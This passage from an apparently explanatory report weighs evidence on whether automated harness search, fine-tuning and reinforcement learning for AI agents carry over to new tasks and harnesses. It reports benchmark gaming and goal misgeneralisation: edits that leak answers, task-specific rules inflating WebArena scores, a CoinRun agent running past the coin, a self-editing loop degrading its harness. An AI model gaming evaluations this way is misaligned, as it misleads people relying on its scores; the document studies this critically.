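I count this as real transfer. The fault was general, so the repair was too, and the gain on a new benchmark depended on how often the fault occurred there. But the repair was also a standard one that the original 49 lines happened to lack. OpenAI's Codex scored 93 on BrowseComp-Plus without any search, and its average over the five benchmarks was almost the same as the evolved harness's.

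The repairs mostly removed crashes and timeouts, and wrong answers didn't become less common overall. GLM-5.3 is a partial exception, since more than half of its gain came from tasks it had answered wrongly with the original harness.

The loop went wrong with GPT-5.6 Luna. In the first round, the model added code that deletes old messages when a conversation gets too long. This sometimes deleted the user's request, so the agent inspected its surroundings repeatedly until time ran out. After reading these long traces, the model judged that the agent was repeating itself, and over three rounds it cut the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6 to 31 per cent. Xu's procedure accepted every version that could run, without comparing its score with the previous version's.

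A later stage of the experiment had the same problem as the refund agent and the gifts. Xu continued the search on a new benchmark and mixed in 20 old tasks that the agent had already solved, to guard against losing old abilities. The last edit added a rule that made one category of tasks impossible to complete on GAIA2, one of the original benchmarks, and the GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38. None of the old tasks that the model read before making that edit belonged to the category.

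Cost savings can also carry over to new tasks. In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched for ways to use fewer tokens in 535 programming environments, then froze the harness before a final evaluation on the 51 public tasks of EdgeBench, a benchmark of long tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the four changes kept from the search cut the cost by a third, from $1,339 to $894, while the average score fell from 44.8 to 42.0. The saving was about the same with Opus 5, which was not used in the search.

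Liu and colleagues also list a "Performance" version that scores 47.2, above the original. But they chose it because it had the highest EdgeBench score among the single changes, so EdgeBench is a validation set for that figure, though not for the cost saving.

### RRSI: rejecting edits that fit only the search tasks

If task-specific edits are the trouble, a program could try to refuse them. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, built one that does. It follows the usual loop with five additional constraints:

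- Each candidate may contain only a limited number of separate edits, and the limit falls as the search goes on.
- The model that proposes edits sees the history of earlier ones, including those that failed.
- Before any scoring, a critic (another model) reads the changed code and rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other logic specific to the benchmark.
- A candidate needs a sufficient score at a reasonable cost.
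- Parts of the harness that have stopped producing gains become candidates for deletion.

The critic has to check each edit before it is scored, because an edit that gives away an answer would score highly and then influence later rounds.

For the score, the researchers first run the unchanged harness several times to estimate the noise $\delta$. A candidate $H'$ must then satisfy

$$\hat S(H')\ge S^*-\delta,$$

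where $\hat S$ is its measured score and $S^*$ the best score so far. This stops a slow decline through many small losses, each of which could pass for noise. It does less against a lucky high score, which passes easily. If the gain $\Delta S$ over the current harness is larger than $\delta$, the relative increase in tokens $\Delta C$ must also satisfy

$$\Delta C\le\beta_0+\beta_1\,\Delta S,$$

so a costlier harness has to earn its cost.

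Xia and colleagues compared RRSI with four earlier methods on legal work, including Meta-Harness and AHE, the method Wang and colleagues used on Terminal-Bench. All five methods searched on the same 120 legal tasks. The table shows the change in points from the starting harness.

| Method | 120 search tasks | 40 new legal tasks | Three other benchmarks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +2.3 | +1.0 |
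| HarnessX | +2.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| TTHE | +1.7 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| AHE | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| RRSI | +1.1 | +2.3 | +4.0 |

The middle column shows little overfitting, though the researchers describe the problem that way. All five methods improved on legal tasks they had never seen, and four of them kept at least nine-tenths of their gain. The earlier methods did poorly under distribution shift, when they were tested on the other benchmarks, which cover other kinds of professional work. For example, a rule about how to lay out a legal memo can improve legal work without being useful for anything else.

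RRSI's gain was larger on the other benchmarks than on its own search tasks, probably because there was more room to improve. The starting harness scored 89.4 on the search tasks but only 39.7 on the others. RRSI gained about a tenth of the points the harness had missed on the search tasks, and about 7 per cent of those it had missed on the others.

When the researchers removed all the constraints, the score on the search tasks rose from 90.5 to 92.8, but the average on the other benchmarks fell from 43.6 to 40.3. Both groups of constraints seem to help, since removing only those on proposals lowered that average to 41.9 and removing only those on acceptance lowered it to 41.0. But the acceptance group includes the critic as well as the score and cost rules, and the researchers didn't test the critic alone, so we don't know how much of the benefit comes from rejecting task-specific edits.

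These tables have no error bars. In programming, RRSI searched on Terminal-Bench and then gained 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified with Opus 4.8 and 2.2 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified can differ by more than either gain, so both could be chance. Language models grade the legal and office tasks, and a harness could become tuned to what those graders favor. Simulators and other fixed tests grade the engineering design tasks, so RRSI's gain of 4.3 points on an engineering benchmark outside the search is somewhat better protected against this problem.

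The RRSI harness also costs more to run. It used 2.42 million tokens per legal task, compared with 1.56 million for the starting harness, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation accounts for part of the gain.

### Why the studies disagree

Results conflict most sharply on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Wang and colleagues found no average gain on 34 held-out tasks. Xu tested 29 held-out tasks from the same benchmark and found gains of 18.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.7 for GLM-5.3 and 10.3 for GLM-5.3-Flash, but no change for GPT-5.6 Luna. Noise could hide a gain of 6 points in Wang and colleagues' study, but probably not one of 12 or 18.

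The starting harnesses probably explain much of the difference. Both had a single tool, but Xu's set no time limit on commands. Wang and colleagues' harness evidently did, because one of the failures they list involved a limit that was too short. Codex raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Xu's held-out tasks from 66.7 to 78.2 per cent, which suggests that well over half of the 18 points came from ordinary engineering that Xu's 49-line harness lacked.

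The studies differ in too many other ways to tell what caused the remaining 6 points or so. Xu's models were newer. His search also used 300 tasks from five benchmarks, each in only one round, while the other search reused the same 45 terminal tasks in every round. I suspect that the variety helped, because a rule that suits only one kind of task is less likely to score well on a mixture. Li and colleagues likewise think that improving results on unrelated task families would require a broader set of tuning tasks. But none of these experiments varied the range of search tasks while holding everything else fixed.

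Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a new task. Most of the searches improved results on new tasks of the same kind, typically by a few points. Gains were small or absent on new kinds of task, unless the search had fixed a fault that also affected those tasks. RRSI is the main exception, and other researchers have not yet repeated its result.

The results also depend on the feedback and on the model editing the agent. The search did worst when the meta agent had to judge success itself, as with GPT-5.4, or when a weaker model misread its own traces and no check compared the versions, as with GPT-5.6 Luna. The shop could avoid both problems by using a fixed grader and rejecting any version that does worse on tasks not used in the search.

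If the refund agent crashes whenever a customer has a long order history, an automated search will probably find a fix that helps every such customer, including those whose kind of request isn't in the suite. But if the crashes are already fixed and the agent fails because it misjudges unusual requests, the search can learn only from the unusual requests among the shop's 50 tasks, none of which involves a gift.

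## Do trained policies keep their gains on new tasks and with new tools?

The other way to improve an agent is to train the model's weights. Developers mostly do this by imitation or by reinforcement learning. In imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, they collect recordings of successful runs, often by a stronger model, and adjust the weights so that their own model becomes more likely to write the same messages. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself, and the training program makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Both methods turn the old weights $\theta$ into new weights $\theta'$. The gain on a task distribution $P$ with harness $h$ is

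$$G_P(h)=J_P(\theta',h)-J_P(\theta,h).$$

Developers usually measure this gain on tasks similar to the training tasks and in the same harness. The gain can be smaller or even negative when users have different tasks or use a different harness.

### Thousands of levels of one game

Reinforcement learning researchers faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. They commonly trained an agent on a video game and reported its score on the same game, so a high score could mean that the agent played well or had memorised the level.

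Cobbe and co-authors built a game called CoinRun to separate the generalisation gap from the effect of distribution shift, and described it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. A program generates as many levels as the researchers want. They train the agent on some levels and test it on others from the same generator, so there is no distribution shift and the difference in score is the generalisation gap, $L-F$.

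CoinRun agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and the gap between performance on training levels and new levels was still noticeable at 16,000. The best agent trained on about two million levels, a new one in every episode. CoinRun agents start from scratch, while a language model has already learned a great deal before it is trained as an agent, so the refund shop can't use these numbers to estimate how many conversations it would need.

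The same group then made Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), they recommend training on 500 levels of each game and testing on new ones. Their agents overfitted heavily in most of the games. In some of the others, the gap between training and test scores was small only because the agents also played badly on the training levels. A small gap therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent performs well on new tasks.

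### The coin and the end of the level

Even with many training levels, a CoinRun agent can learn the wrong goal. In every ordinary level, the coin is at the far right, next to a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and co-authors trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but they often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

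The training levels could not have revealed this. Let $R_{\text{coin}}$ be 1 if the agent reaches the coin, and $R_{\text{end}}$ be 1 if it reaches the end of the level. When the coin is always at the end, the two scores agree on every level $x$ and every run $\tau$, so for any policy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,[R_{\text{coin}}(x,\tau)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,[R_{\text{end}}(x,\tau)].$$

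Training rewards both goals equally, and testing on even a million new levels from the same generator can't distinguish them, because the coin is at the end of those levels too. The likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the stubbed tests. A held-out set from the same generator can show that $L-F$ is zero, but the failure is in $F-C$.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment in which the agent trained on 100,000 levels, many more than the 16,000 at which Cobbe and co-authors still saw overfitting. When the coin was moved, the agent got it in 59.13 per cent of levels. A simple baseline agent got it 55.50 per cent of the time, so the result is little evidence that the trained agent had partly learned the goal. Any agent that runs right will often bump into the coin. The experimenters thought the extra 3.6 points might come only from avoiding monsters and lava, since the trained agent didn't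 seek the coin out and kept running right past it. Langosco and co-authors similarly used an invisible coin to estimate how often an agent that ignored coins would miss one. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

Langosco and co-authors found that the failure became rarer as they placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one. This slight variation fixed a failure that training on 100,000 levels without it had not, but a developer has to know which feature to vary.

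The refund agent could have the same fault. If none of its tasks are gift requests, where the person asking for the refund is not the person who paid, a policy of refunding whoever asks scores the same as a policy of refunding whoever paid, no matter how many tasks there are.

### Seven coding models on Django

Most recent evidence on trained language-model agents comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified takes 46 per cent of its 500 tasks from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, used this to run a fairly generous test of transfer. They took seven public models that other groups had trained to fix SWE-bench-style bugs and gave them different tasks in the same codebase:

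- In generation, the model writes a missing method (a function belonging to a class) from a description and the rest of the file.
- In completion, it gets the first half of a method and writes the second half.
- In repair, it gets a file with one broken method and the resulting error report, and writes a correct version of the method.

Each kind has 359 test cases, and Django's own tests grade the model's answers. The model answers in a single message, without a harness. The researchers added LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, as a more distant test. The table shows each group's change, in percentage points, from its starting model.

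| Trained model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
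| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |

The models made large gains on SWE-bench, but their scores on the other tests fell in 18 cases and rose in 10. Shibaev and colleagues conclude that training for SWE-bench didn't improve coding in general. The scores in the SWE-bench column are probably somewhat too high, because they come from the groups that built the models. DeepSWE-Preview's reported score is 42.2 per cent, but Bjarnason and colleagues measured 34.4 per cent.

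Two of the seven models, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B, account for nearly nine-tenths of the net loss on the Django tasks. They are also the two that sometimes ignored the required answer format. The other five lost an average of only 1.6 points, so most of the models are better described as failing to improve than as damaged by training.

Six of the seven models also improved slightly on generation, but this is weak evidence of transfer. If between a tenth and a fifth of outcomes differ between a model and its base, the standard error of each change is about 2 points. Four of the six gains are also measured against the same base score, so if that base model scored low by chance, all four gains would be too large.

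The format errors matter because they are easier to fix than a lost skill. On generation, SWE-agent-LM-7B solved 169 fewer methods than its base model. In 113 cases, a correct answer turned into one that the test program could not run, typically because the model had wrapped its code in the tags it used as an agent. A few lines of code to remove the tags might have recovered many of these answers. Another 54 answers had broken indentation. Across all seven models, format and parsing errors caused 47 per cent of the new failures, and errors in the code itself caused the rest.

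Shibaev and colleagues also trained two of the base models themselves, on one Django task at a time. They kept methods from related classes together, in either the training data or the test data. Each model improved by 5 to 23 points on the task it was trained on, but scores on the other tasks fell in 13 of 18 comparisons. Training on repair improved generation by 5.0 points for the larger model and 2.8 for the smaller one, while training on generation made both models worse at repair. The researchers used one reasonable training recipe and didn't try to optimise it, so a better one might produce more transfer.

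### Better in the harness, worse without it

An experiment in the appendix of the Django study complicates its conclusion. Shibaev and colleagues gave the generation task to two of the trained models and their base models inside SWE-agent, the harness used in training. The prompt no longer included the file's contents, so the agent had to open the file, write the method and submit it within ten steps.

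| Model | No harness | SWE-agent, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (base) | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (base) | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% |

For the small model, training raised the score by 24.5 points with the harness and lowered it by 47.1 points without it. Whether training made the model better at generation therefore depends on the harness used.

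The large model's training transferred to a new task. After learning to fix reported bugs, the model beat its base model by 31 points at writing missing methods, as long as it could work in the familiar harness. It had probably carried over skill in using the harness, such as opening the right file quickly and submitting correctly. With 75 steps instead of ten, the trained model's score rose to 63.5 per cent, so it had mostly been running out of steps. The researchers couldn't afford to run the other models with 75 steps, so it is unknown whether the base model would have caught up too. If it had, that would suggest the training taught mainly speed.

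Shibaev and colleagues read the same results as support for their position, because the trained 32B model never did much better than its base model does with no harness. That comparison, which puts the gain from training at about two points, is the right one for someone who only wants a method written. The gain of 31 points is more relevant to someone who needs an agent to navigate a codebase on its own.

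The study covers small open models, most of them built on a 2024 model. The researchers also tested larger commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which solved about 77 to 88 per cent of the cases on all three Django tasks without task-specific training. Narrow specialisation may therefore be less of a problem for large models trained on many kinds of task, but the study has no before-and-after comparison for any of them.

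### Four models in four harnesses

The Django study mostly changed the tasks, while Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, kept the tasks the same and changed the harness. They built a program that translates messages between a harness and a model, so that they could run an open model in an unmodified harness such as Claude Code. They tested four fine-tuned models and their base models on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses. OpenCode is an open-source terminal agent similar to Claude Code, and mini-swe-agent is a harness of about 100 lines in which the agent can only type commands. The figures in brackets are the gains over the base model in the same harness, $G_P(h)$, in percentage points.

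| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% (+23.6) | 44.2% (+21.0) | 8.4% (−10.0) | 37.6% (+29.6) |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% (+25.2) | 33.4% (+10.2) | 35.8% (+17.4) | 26.4% (+18.4) |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% (+21.5) | 50.8% (+27.6) | 26.2% (+7.8) | 15.6% (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
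| Nebius | 49.7% (+24.5) | 46.0% (+19.2) | 35.8% (+8.2) | 20.4% (+6.4) |

SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained on runs recorded in OpenHands. SWE-Lego's score fell from 52.6 per cent in OpenHands to 44.2 per cent in Claude Code, and Nebius's fell from 49.7 per cent to 20.4 per cent in mini-swe-agent. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning caused the divergence, because the base models' scores vary less between harnesses. The gap between the best and worst harness is 21 points for Qwen3-32B and 14 for Qwen3-30B, but 28 to 44 points for the fine-tuned models.

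This is only partly convincing, because a model with low scores has less room to fall. SWE-Lego lost 16 per cent of its score when moved from OpenHands to Claude Code, but the base model lost 20 per cent. SWE-Lego's fall is therefore not evidence that its training depended on OpenHands, and its gain over the base model hardly changed. The evidence from the Nebius model is stronger. It lost 59 per cent of its score when moved to mini-swe-agent, while its base model lost 44 per cent, and the gain from training shrank from 24.5 to 6.4 points.

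The fine-tuned models beat their base models in 11 of the 12 combinations outside OpenHands. The average gain was 23.7 points in OpenHands and 13.6 in the other harnesses, so a little over half of it carried over. The true share may be higher, because the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores come from other groups' reports, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran all the tests in the other three harnesses themselves. If those groups reported favourable runs or settings, the difference in procedure explains part of each drop.

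### Lost skill and plain incompatibility

The only negative gain, SWE-Lego's in OpenCode, occurred because the model writes its tool calls in a format that OpenCode's parser doesn't recognise. In most runs the harness didn't find a single valid action, so the action $g_h(m_t)$ in the formula for a policy was usually empty. The score of 8.4 per cent therefore shows almost nothing about how well the model would fix bugs if OpenCode could parse its tool calls.

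Training had also limited SERA-32B and Nex-N1 to 32,768 tokens of context. This conflicted with Claude Code's built-in limit of 32,000 output tokens, so requests that had worked in OpenHands failed. Thangarajah and colleagues extended the models' context with a standard technique, and the table shows the scores after this fix. They also tried Codex as a test harness but gave up because it stopped responding after 10 to 18 exchanges with their translation program.

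The difference between incompatibility and a lost skill matters to someone choosing a model, because incompatibility is easy to find and often easy to fix. A handful of test runs would reveal that the harness can't read the model's tool calls, and a translator or a longer context may be enough to fix the problem. A lost skill is harder to notice because the agent still makes valid calls and appears to work normally. It fixes fewer bugs, but detecting the drop takes the hundreds of tasks calculated earlier.

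Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the remaining loss to planning. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning phase, OpenHands plans throughout the run, and mini-swe-agent has no planning structure. A model trained in one harness may learn habits specific to it, such as when to stop reading files and start editing. To test whether planning matters, the researchers gave Qwen3-Coder-30B, running in Claude Code, a plan written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen's score rose from 42.8 to 57.8 per cent.

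This shows that a good plan helps, but not that a mismatch in planning habits caused the drops. The stronger model could explore the codebase before writing the plan, so the plan may have contained much of the solution. The harnesses also differ in their tool formats and how they handle long conversations, among other things, and the researchers acknowledge that their design doesn't separate the effect of planning from these differences.

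Their own training experiment gives a cleaner measure of transfer because this time they ran both the base model and the trained model themselves. They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful runs recorded in Claude Code, each with a planning phase, and tested it in other harnesses.

| Harness | Gain without a planning step | Gain when both models plan first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, the version used in training | +10.0 | +7.6 |
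| OpenCode | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| mini-swe-agent | +3.8 | +5.2 |

The researchers report larger gains of 3.4 points for OpenCode and 7.0 for mini-swe-agent, but those figures compare the trained model using a plan with the base model using none, so they include the benefit of planning itself. In a like-for-like comparison, between a sixth and two-thirds of the gain carried over to the other harnesses. The gains in OpenCode are small enough to be chance, given how much repeated runs of one agent vary on this benchmark. The trained model also did slightly better in a newer version of Claude Code, at 54.6 per cent compared with 52.8, so an ordinary update to the harness does not appear to have hurt it.

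### Does reinforcement learning transfer better than imitation?

The DCAS experiment used only imitation training, which rewards a model for reproducing each message of a recording, including details that matter only in one harness. Reinforcement learning might transfer better because it scores the result and leaves the model free to reach it in any way.

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for agents that build machine-learning models. Reinforcement learning had been too slow for this work because each attempt involves training a model on a large dataset. The researchers therefore used language models to generate 848 small tasks based on 60 real ones from MLE-bench. Each task has at most 200 data points, which cut the average time to run an attempt's code from 196 to 14 seconds.

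In their method, the model attempts each task several times, and the training program compares the rewards within the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu_r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. A valid submission in the correct format earns 0.4, and one that also reaches the bronze-medal threshold earns 0.7. If three of four attempts earn 0.4 and one earns 0.7, the best attempt gets $\hat A=1.73$ and the others get −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the best attempt more likely and those in the other three less likely.

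To train models by imitation, the researchers fine-tuned the same base models on recordings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 solving the 60 original tasks. They then tested all the models on 62 other data-science competitions, with two harnesses that were not used in the reinforcement learning. The table gives a score based on the agent's rank among human competitors, with the share of valid submissions in brackets.

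| Model and harness | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, MLE-Agent | 9.6 (27%) | 0.7 (3%) | 12.6 (40%) |
| Qwen3-14B, AIDE | 37.7 (74%) | 27.5 (63%) | 37.9 (76%) |
| Qwen3-30B, MLE-Agent | 29.1 (71%) | 7.3 (18%) | 38.6 (84%) |
| Qwen3-30B, AIDE | 26.0 (60%) | 28.1 (66%) | 28.7 (77%) |

Models trained by imitation did badly in MLE-Agent, while those trained with reinforcement learning matched or beat the base model in every comparison. Results on MLE-bench's 22 easiest competitions were similar but less certain. Across two new harnesses and two model sizes, the models trained with reinforcement learning won one to three more medals than the base model in three of the four comparisons, and the same number in the fourth.

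Much of the collapse under imitation seems to come from incompatibility with the harness. After imitation training, Qwen3-30B made a valid submission in only about 11 of the 62 competitions when run in MLE-Agent, compared with 44 for the base model. If invalid submissions score zero, its valid submissions averaged about 41, the same as the base model's. So the imitation-trained model may have been no worse at machine learning, but bad at making valid submissions in that harness. Reinforcement learning had an advantage here because its reward included 0.3 for a valid submission file.

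The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Imitation used 60 tasks and reinforcement learning used 848, so the models trained by reinforcement learning were trained on far more varied tasks. Measuring the method's own contribution would require training by imitation on successful runs from the same 848 tasks.

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was trained by reinforcement learning, so that method alone does not guarantee that gains will carry over to new tasks. When only the result is scored, an agent can find its own way to reach it, but it can also learn a different goal that happens to give the same result in training.

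### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in eight harness configurations

The best evidence that a trained model can keep its performance across harnesses comes from a much larger model, V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek (2026) ran it in eight configurations of six harnesses, with the same weights, tasks and sampling settings. DeepSWE v1.1 in the table is a software-engineering benchmark, not the model DeepSWE-Preview.

| Harness | Named in DeepSeek's account of its reinforcement learning | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
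|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | no | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | yes | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | yes | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | yes | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | yes | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | yes | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | no | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | yes | 65.5% | 85.0% |

Scores with the best and worst harnesses differ by 8.7 points on the first benchmark and 6.5 on the second. These gaps are much smaller than the 28 to 44 points for the fine-tuned models in the DCAS study. Scores with four versions of Claude Code differ by only 1.4 points on the first benchmark and 1.1 on the second. DeepSeek concludes that the model's abilities are not "tightly coupled" to one harness.

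This is mostly a test on familiar harnesses, however. DeepSeek trained the model in several versions of Claude Code, in OpenCode and Pi, and in its own harness. Of the harnesses tested, only mini-SWE and Codex are missing from its account of the training, and mini-SWE is similar to DeepSeek's Minimal mode, since both have a single command-line tool. Codex is therefore the main test of transfer. The model did about as well there as in OpenCode, which it had trained in, so the unfamiliar harness doesn't seem to have hurt its performance much. But this is only one harness, and the company that built the model ran the test.

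Seemingly small differences between harnesses can still change a comparison. DeepSeek's headline score on DeepSWE is 74.2 per cent using mini-SWE, the benchmark's official harness, and the report compares it with 74.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5. A customer who runs the DeepSeek model in Codex should expect a score closer to 65.6 per cent on such tasks.

DeepSeek credits the variety of environments and tool formats in its training data. That explanation fits the CoinRun result. In a single harness, a policy that reads the tool descriptions and one that has memorised the tools' names can get equal scores, so training on those scores doesn't favour the first. Their scores would differ across several harnesses with different tools, just as moving the coin made it possible to distinguish going to the coin from going to the end of the level.

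Nex-N1's results are evidence against the explanation that variety in training produced DeepSeek's result, or at least suggest that variety isn't enough. Nex-N1 was also trained on runs in several formats, yet it scored 50.8 per cent in Claude Code and only 15.6 per cent in mini-swe-agent. But Nex-N1 has 32 billion weights and DeepSeek's model has 552 billion, and only DeepSeek's account describes large-scale reinforcement learning in the harnesses themselves. We can't tell how much of DeepSeek's result comes from variety and how much from scale without an experiment that trains one copy of a model in a single harness and another copy in several, using the same method and amount of data.

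If the refund shop trained a model on its own past conversations, the training data would have little variety because every conversation would use the same payment tool. The trained agent could do well on past conversations set aside for testing and still fail when the shop changed its payment provider.

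## How is a held-out evaluation built, and how does it stop being held out?

When the refund shop's manager says that the agent works on new requests, "new requests" could mean next month's refunds, or exchanges and warranty claims that the agent has never handled, or work outside customer service. Each claim needs a different held-out set. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of generality and checks whether 17 agent benchmarks have the right kind of held-out set for their level.

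| Claim about the agent | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific: it handles more cases of the same kind | cases from the same distribution | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific: it can still do one task, such as booking a flight, when conditions change | cases from a different distribution | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general: it can do any task in a domain, such as web browsing | whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
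| General-purpose: it works across domains | whole domains | 0 of 2 |

This count is generous, because a benchmark passed even if its makers had only said they would add a suitable held-out set. Seven of the 17 had no held-out set and no stated plan for one. The researchers often had to guess which level of generality a benchmark was meant for, and the survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) notes that studies still claim different levels without making clear which one they mean.

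WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites, shows why the level matters. In 2024 an agent called STeP led its leaderboard with a score of 35.8 per cent, over 10 points ahead of the next agent. Its developers had written rules for the specific tasks in the benchmark. To open a Reddit user's profile, for instance, STeP adds "/user/" and the name to the site's address, which would stop working if Reddit changed the format of its addresses. If each rule had a 2 per cent chance of having broken, a task that relied on 24 of them would fail 38 per cent of the time.

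STeP's developers wanted an agent for fixed tasks known in advance, and the rules make sense for that purpose. But a company choosing a web agent would be wrong to expect 35.8 per cent accuracy on its own tasks. WebArena would need altered versions of its sites that developers hadn't seen to support the task-specific claim, and tasks on entirely new sites to support the domain-general claim. Kapoor and colleagues predict that STeP's accuracy would drop drastically on new sites, though they didn't test this.

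More recent work sometimes tests the two claims separately. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a web agent trained on machine-written tasks on WebArena's sites. Its developers tested it on 381 tasks that other people wrote for the same sites, and on ServiceNow, a business platform that doesn't appear in the training data.

### Splitting by group and by date

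Suppose the shop sets aside a random fifth of last year's conversations for the test. One customer wrote four times about the same kettle. Three of those conversations end up in the development data and one in the test. The agent may pass that test because the developer has already read most of the dispute. The shop can prevent this by keeping all of each customer's conversations in the same set.

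Shibaev and colleagues similarly kept related Django classes on the same side of their split. In Django's code, a class can inherit methods from a parent class and replace some with its own versions, which may differ by only a line or two. A random split could put the parent's version in the training data and the child's in the test set. They prevented this by keeping each class together with all its ancestors and descendants, which left 3,180 training examples alongside the 359 test cases.

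Grouping leaves fewer independent cases to test on. It removes only the connections that somebody thought of, so unrelated classes can still contain copied code. It also doesn't affect what a model learned before the experiment. The Django code dates from April 2022 and was public, so the base models may well have seen the answers to all 359 cases. This matters less when researchers compare a trained model with its own base model, since both had the same exposure.

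A split by date deals with that earlier exposure. For their more distant test, Shibaev and colleagues used the 341 LiveCodeBench problems added after 1 October 2024, which a model can't have memorised if its training data ended before then. But one of their base models, Qwen3-32B, belongs to a family released in 2025, so its data may include some of these problems. Each new generation of models shortens the safe period and leaves fewer tasks in it. New tasks may also be harder than old ones, so a lower score after the cut-off doesn't prove contamination. For example, if the shop tuned its agent on the year up to December and tested it on January, the agent would have to handle many returned Christmas presents.

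### Secret answers and secret tasks

Keeping the answers secret prevents an agent from copying them and a developer from training on them. In NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, developers download the questions and send their model's answers to a central platform for scoring. They could still answer the questions by hand and tune the model on those answers. Secrecy also makes errors harder to diagnose, because developers can't compare a wrong answer with the right one.

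If the tasks are secret too, the developer can't tune the agent to them, but somebody else has to run the agent. When the model runs on its maker's servers, the evaluator has to send the tasks there. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) shows how precautions to keep the tasks secret can affect a score. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. Land's system solved 76.1 per cent of the public puzzles in his own test and 72.9 per cent of the semi-private ones in the official test. The official test used a mode that stops OpenAI from retaining the data but also disables tool calls.

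Land attributes the 3.2-point gap partly to this restriction, partly to an unstable connection, and partly to real difficulty with new puzzles. Chance could also explain it, because with 120 public puzzles, the standard error of the public score alone is about 4 points.

Scores can still reveal information about secret tasks, so evaluators limit submissions. By the counting argument used earlier for CI, cutting the number of pass/fail answers from 50 to five reduces the tasks needed for the same accuracy from about 21,300 to about 4,000. But a developer who loses one of her five submissions to a formatting error learns almost nothing about the agent from it. Limits also apply to each team separately, so overfitting can still happen across a whole field. The 2025 ARC Prize competition had 1,455 teams, so even with one submission each, the winning score would have been the best of 1,455.

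### ARC-AGI-3's three sets

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of games without instructions, combines most of these precautions. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes three sets.

| Set | Games | Who can see the games |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | anyone |
| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize, and the companies whose servers run the models it tests |
| Fully private | 55 | ARC Prize and a very small number of partners, for the prize competition |

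The foundation never includes scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. To show how little those scores mean, it published a program that scores 100 per cent on all 25 games by replaying human moves.

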